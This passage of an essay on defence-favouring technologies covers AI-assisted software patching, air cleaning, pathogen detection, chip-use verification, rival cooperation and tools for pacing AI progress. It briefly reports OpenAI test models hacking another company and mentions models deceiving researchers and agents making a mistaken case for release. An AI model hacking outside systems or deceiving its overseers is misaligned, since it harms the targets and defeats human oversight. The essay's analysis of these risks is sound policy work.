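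| Automated alignment research | Unproven, because the same agents can improve capabilities | Uncertain | The agents produce a convincing but mistaken case for releasing a dangerous system |

Data filtering has the best evidence of differential benefit, but a $100 expense would do little to stop a determined attacker. Work on honesty probably comes closest to a clear benefit overall. Success would make it easier to find a model's other faults, and models don't seem to become honest just by getting bigger. The case for this work would be much stronger if researchers could show that their methods still work on a model that is trying to deceive them.

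## Which protective technologies come closest to a clear benefit?

Some researchers try to protect people from what AI models might do, without changing the models themselves. Repairing a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, keeps out a criminal, a hostile government or a misaligned AI equally well. People who disagree about which of these is the greatest danger can still agree on the repair. But many tools that protect people can also be used to attack them.

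### What makes a technology favour defence?

In military scholarship, the offence-defence balance compares how much attackers and defenders must each invest to win. A technology favours defence if it helps defenders more than attackers when both have it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of AI and cyberattacks, credits Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe with applying the idea to cybersecurity in 2019. They found that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later.

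A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search it separately with the same AI tool, which finds each flaw with probability q. The defender repairs a share f of the flaws she finds before the attacker can use them. On average, the attacker is left with 100 × q × (1 − f × q) usable flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw (q) | Usable flaws if she repairs all she finds | If she repairs half | If she repairs 3% |
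|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 49 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 88 |

If the defender repairs every flaw she finds, improving the tool helps the attacker until the tool can find half of the flaws, after which further improvements help the defender. If she repairs half or fewer of the flaws she finds, every improvement helps the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the more general point that defenders benefit only if they invest in defence.

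The order of access matters because it changes f. A defender who gets the tool six months early can make many of her repairs before any attacker starts looking.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026. It let about 50 organisations that maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that it had not been released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

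Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

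The gap between findings and fixes then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic listed 37,966 findings but had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it because they did not describe real vulnerabilities.

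Poireault (2026) covered this analysis for a security magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The headline is fair for the open-source scans, but these figures leave out the flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software. The number of open-source fixes is probably also higher than reported, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

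The fixes are about 3% of the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public. If that were the true repair rate, a better search tool would mostly help attackers, as the last column of the table shows. Companies that repair their own code do much better. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. So better search can favour defenders at Mozilla even if it favours attackers when the target is a volunteer project.

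There is little sign so far that attackers have benefited from the published flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. But this count excludes attacks that nobody has detected.

The shortage of people is easy to see at OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the project received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Only about one vulnerability report in ten led to a published flaw, but someone had to investigate the others too. If each report or enquiry took four hours, 70 a month would occupy nearly two full-time engineers.

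Attackers can take advantage of this. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that AI can write a plausible but false report in seconds, while an expert may need days to check it. Attackers could also offer a tired maintainer a "repair" that hides a new flaw. The paper cites research in which automated defences caught only about 62% of such attempts.

Even an effective repair can help attackers if users are slow to install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Developers usually keep a flaw private while they prepare a repair, but in an open-source project the repair may reveal the flaw. Madhavapeddy therefore wants projects to release repairs faster.

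Some evidence suggests that attackers have no built-in advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When the defenders had to keep their services running, agents appeared to be about as good at defence as at attack, with no statistically significant difference. But the study may have missed a real difference. The contestants also had to follow the same rules, whereas a real attacker can choose a weak target and wait.

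The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the balance between attackers and defenders is unsettled and depends partly on who gets access to AI models, what research people fund, and what standards they set for using AI. A hospital needs to know that a security tool is reliable before installing it, while a criminal can try again if a tool fails.

Anthropic's head start will not last long. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations, and said it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Paying people to check, repair and update software is therefore safer than paying for more discovery. It raises f without raising q, and an attacker can do very little with a repaired program.

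### Defences that work against any disease

A vaccine usually has to match a particular pathogen, which is a problem if someone uses AI to design a new pathogen. Air cleaning works against many pathogens because it targets the way they spread. Infected people breathe out tiny particles, and ventilation, filters or ultraviolet lamps remove these particles or make them harmless.

The amount of virus in a room settles at a level inversely proportional to how fast it is removed. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, and lamps have the same effect as another eight replacements, the level falls by 80%. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and three-quarters of infections happen in rooms with lamps. If infections in those rooms also fall by 80%, each person infects 3 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), or 1.2 others. The outbreak grows much more slowly but doesn't stop.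 If infections in those rooms fall by 90% instead, each person infects just under one other, and the outbreak shrinks.

Ultraviolet light's ability to disinfect air is well established. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals became infected when the air was untreated, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on. Results in people are less impressive. A trial in Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found no significant reduction in respiratory infections in its main comparison. One likely reason is that residents also caught infections in places without lamps.

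Early detection gives people time to use these defences. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had diagnosed any cases of paralysis, and health officials offered booster vaccinations to young children. The scientists were testing for a known virus, but a newer method reads all the genetic material in a sample and may reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. If infections double every three days, an outbreak is about 25 times smaller when it is found two weeks earlier.

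The main misuse of detection is surveillance. Sewage contains traces of drugs and human DNA as well as viruses, so a government could use the same samples to watch a neighbourhood or even a single building. Health agencies can reduce this risk by sampling large areas and deleting human DNA sequences.

Air cleaning is harder to misuse. Lamps and filters protect everyone in the room, and an attacker can't learn anything about making pathogens from their designs. A state with clean air in its own buildings might still be more willing to release a disease, just as a vaccine could embolden an attacker. Badly designed lamps can also hurt people's eyes or produce harmful ozone, but engineers can measure and correct these problems.

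Sandberg also suggests universal vaccines against whole families of pathogens and better screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA need to do more than compare orders with a list of known dangers, because a new pathogen won't be on the list. Unlike air cleaning, screening may depend on secrecy, because anyone with a copy of the software could keep changing a dangerous sequence until it passed.

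### Checking how AI chips are used

Rivals who agree to limit AI need to know whether the other side is keeping the agreement. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could watch the chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training, which is a short code that changes if the model's weights change.
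2. The developer keeps records of its training runs that account for these fingerprints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints, and rerun short parts of the recorded training to check that the results match.

Large violations are easy to catch this way. If a forbidden training run uses 10% of a country's chips and inspectors check 50 at random, they have a 0.5% chance of missing it (0.9⁵⁰). If it uses 1% of the chips, that chance rises to about 60%. Inspectors can't find the run at all if its chips are in a building they don't know about.

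Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that methods for verifying chip use are still at an early stage. A state could tamper with its chips, so either the hardware must resist physical attack or inspectors must add other checks, such as tracking particular shipments.

It helps that very few companies can make advanced chips. Sandberg reviewed past bans and found that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. He notes that the United States used this near-monopoly to restrict sales to China.

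Verification could also be misused. If a few governments or companies must approve every chip, they could keep everyone else out of AI. A chip that reports what it is doing could also reveal a company's research or a customer's private data. A good design would disclose only whether a chip is following the agreed rule, and would let outsiders examine how it does so.

### What could rivals safely develop together?

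A verification method is much more convincing if both sides helped to build it. But working together could also give a rival useful technology. Bucknall and colleagues considered four areas of technical AI safety and asked of each whether cooperation might:

- advance the most capable AI in the world;
- help a rival catch up or get ahead;
- reveal other sensitive information, for example about weapons or computer networks;
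- give a rival the chance to do deliberate harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | More capable AI | Help for a rival | Sensitive information | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
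| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and shared protocols were the most suitable areas for cooperation between rival states. Verification usually confirms a claim a developer has already made, so a rival needn't learn from it how to build better AI. However, inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a state could build a backdoor into the verification system to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people to find backdoors.

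Protocols include standards for reporting AI accidents and for deciding when a model is too dangerous. They mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that a country will use the process of drafting them to promote rules that suit its own companies.

Infrastructure is riskier because a shared computing centre can train dangerous models as well as test safe ones. Evaluations can require secret knowledge, such as how someone might attack a power grid. They can also reveal ways to get more out of a model, such as step-by-step prompting. Bucknall and colleagues still don't advise rivals to avoid these two areas. Some evaluations, such as testing whether models give biased answers, require few secrets.

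These ratings are the researchers' judgements and cover only the risks of cooperation. Protocols got the best ratings, but rivals could agree on a protocol that makes almost no difference. Verification may be the better choice despite its slightly higher risk, because an agreement to limit AI could depend on it.

The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither could start a war by accident. But sharing a safety device achieves little if the people who receive it don't use it, and Sandberg notes that the American military resisted these locks for years and may even have set the codes to strings of zeros.

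### AI for better decisions

Leaders might handle AI better if they could see its dangers sooner and reach agreements more easily. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, an unfinished proposal from the research organisation Forethought, applies differential technological development to AI's own abilities. It recommends speeding up AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, teaching and making agreements, which it calls "artificial wisdom".

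Forecasting could help competitors agree to slow down. Suppose two companies would both slow down if they thought the risk of a disaster was above 10%. One estimates the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, so they can't agree. If an AI with a good forecasting record convinces both that the risk is 15%, they have a reason to make a deal. Forethought points out that a country can benefit when its rival has such tools too, because an agreement needs two willing sides.

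There is some evidence that AI can do parts of this work. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI model it tested did slightly worse than top human forecasters, but the institute expected AI to match them around late 2026. In an experiment published in 2024, Google DeepMind had an AI write statements meant to find common ground between people who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time. Negotiating an arms treaty is much harder, since each side has secrets and reasons to lie.

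These tools are also easy to misuse. A dictator could forecast where the next protest will start, and a negotiator could use AI to find the worst terms the other side will accept. If governments all rely on the same few models, the owners of those models could influence many governments at once, and those governments would make the same mistakes.

Forethought would combine these tools with limits on the most dangerous abilities. It is most worried about AI that can automate AI research, because progress might then become too fast to control. Its plan would allow only an international project to train AI that used more than a set amount of computing power and was meant to automate AI research or produce catastrophic technologies. Companies could train other large models under supervision, with regular tests during training.

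Governments could encourage the helpful abilities with grants, prizes or promises to buy a system once it reaches a certain standard. Forethought expects companies to have little reason to cheat, because they could still make money from permitted models.

The two kinds of AI are hard to separate. One reader asked how the rule would define AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research. Forethought admits that someone might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. The problem has probably grown, since by 2026 leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research with general-purpose models. A rule against this ability might ban most of the best models, including those best at forecasting.

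### Can anyone sort defence from offence in advance?

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader strategy in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He wants faster progress on defences against disease, cyberattacks, physical disasters and false information. He prefers defences that work without a central authority, because an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them.

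This preference matters when technologies conflict. Bostrom, for example, listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Air cleaning and software repair suit Buterin's approach well. Chip verification is a harder case because somebody has to run it.

Nielsen thinks people can often tell whether a current technology reduces risk, but that the long-run effects of new ones are much harder to judge. Many technologies have a defensive and an offensive side. Nuclear weapons kept to retaliate after an attack are meant to prevent war, but they can also destroy a country. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments manipulate them. Bostrom treats some geoengineering as dangerous, while other people see it as protection against climate change. Many people told Nielsen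 that the answer in such cases was obvious, but they gave opposite answers.

Experts can also miss an offensive use. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth bombers.

Sandberg accepts that foresight often fails but thinks people can often predict the effects of a technology if its dangers follow from its basic purpose, if it improves gradually, or if it spreads slowly. Technical solutions work best when they act directly on the cause of a problem, when people agree on how to measure success, and when they build on an existing technique.

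By these standards, air cleaning comes closest to a clear benefit. It acts directly on the spread of disease, engineers can measure what it removes, and filters and lamps already exist. Repairing software is nearly as good, though finding flaws deserves less credit. Early detection does well if health agencies protect people's privacy. Chip verification could prevent a greater disaster than any of these, but its value depends on who controls it. Forecasting and negotiation tools have the least predictable effects, because people can use better judgement for any purpose.

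None of these technologies is harmless in every use. Even lamps that clean the air could protect the staff of a secret weapons laboratory. But the staff could wear gas masks instead, so the lamps add little to the danger, whereas in a school they may be the only protection that works all day.

Sandberg adds that good defensive projects don't need everyone's approval. If five funders judge a project independently, and each has a 30% chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one will pay for it is 83%. But if each has a 30% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a good one, the chance that at least one will fund it is also 83%. Having many funders therefore helps mainly with projects like air cleaning, where a mistake would do limited harm.

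### Tools for slowing AI on purpose

If AI advances faster than people can build defences, they may want to slow it down. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several other founders of Anthropic.

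*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had hacked another company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi emphasises that the signatories asked only for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on whether or when to use the tools.

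The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories argued no company or country can slow automated research alone. They did not describe the tools they wanted, which helped attract signatures but left the hardest questions open. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who now works at another company, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

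The tools would have to measure automated research, which may be harder to spot than a big training run. Thousands of AI agents could run small experiments on the same chips that serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would need to tell these experiments apart from customer use without reading the customers' data. Counting a company's chips would give only an upper limit on how much research it was doing.

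They would also have to catch violations quickly. Suppose automated research makes progress five times as fast as the agreed pace. A company that secretly breaks the agreement for three months makes 15 months of progress while its rivals make three, so it gets a year ahead. If inspectors catch it after two weeks, its lead is only about two months.

Finally, governments would have to agree on what would trigger a slowdown, who could order one, and when it would end. In January 2025, Buterin suggested one design that would cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if milder measures failed. Large-scale AI chips would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies, and each approval would cover all such chips worldwide.

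The design is meant to stop anyone from shutting down a rival's chips while keeping their own running. It would require little surveillance, since nobody would need to know what each chip was doing. But any one of the three bodies could withhold its approval and stop everyone's chips, including those being used to repair software or look for new diseases.
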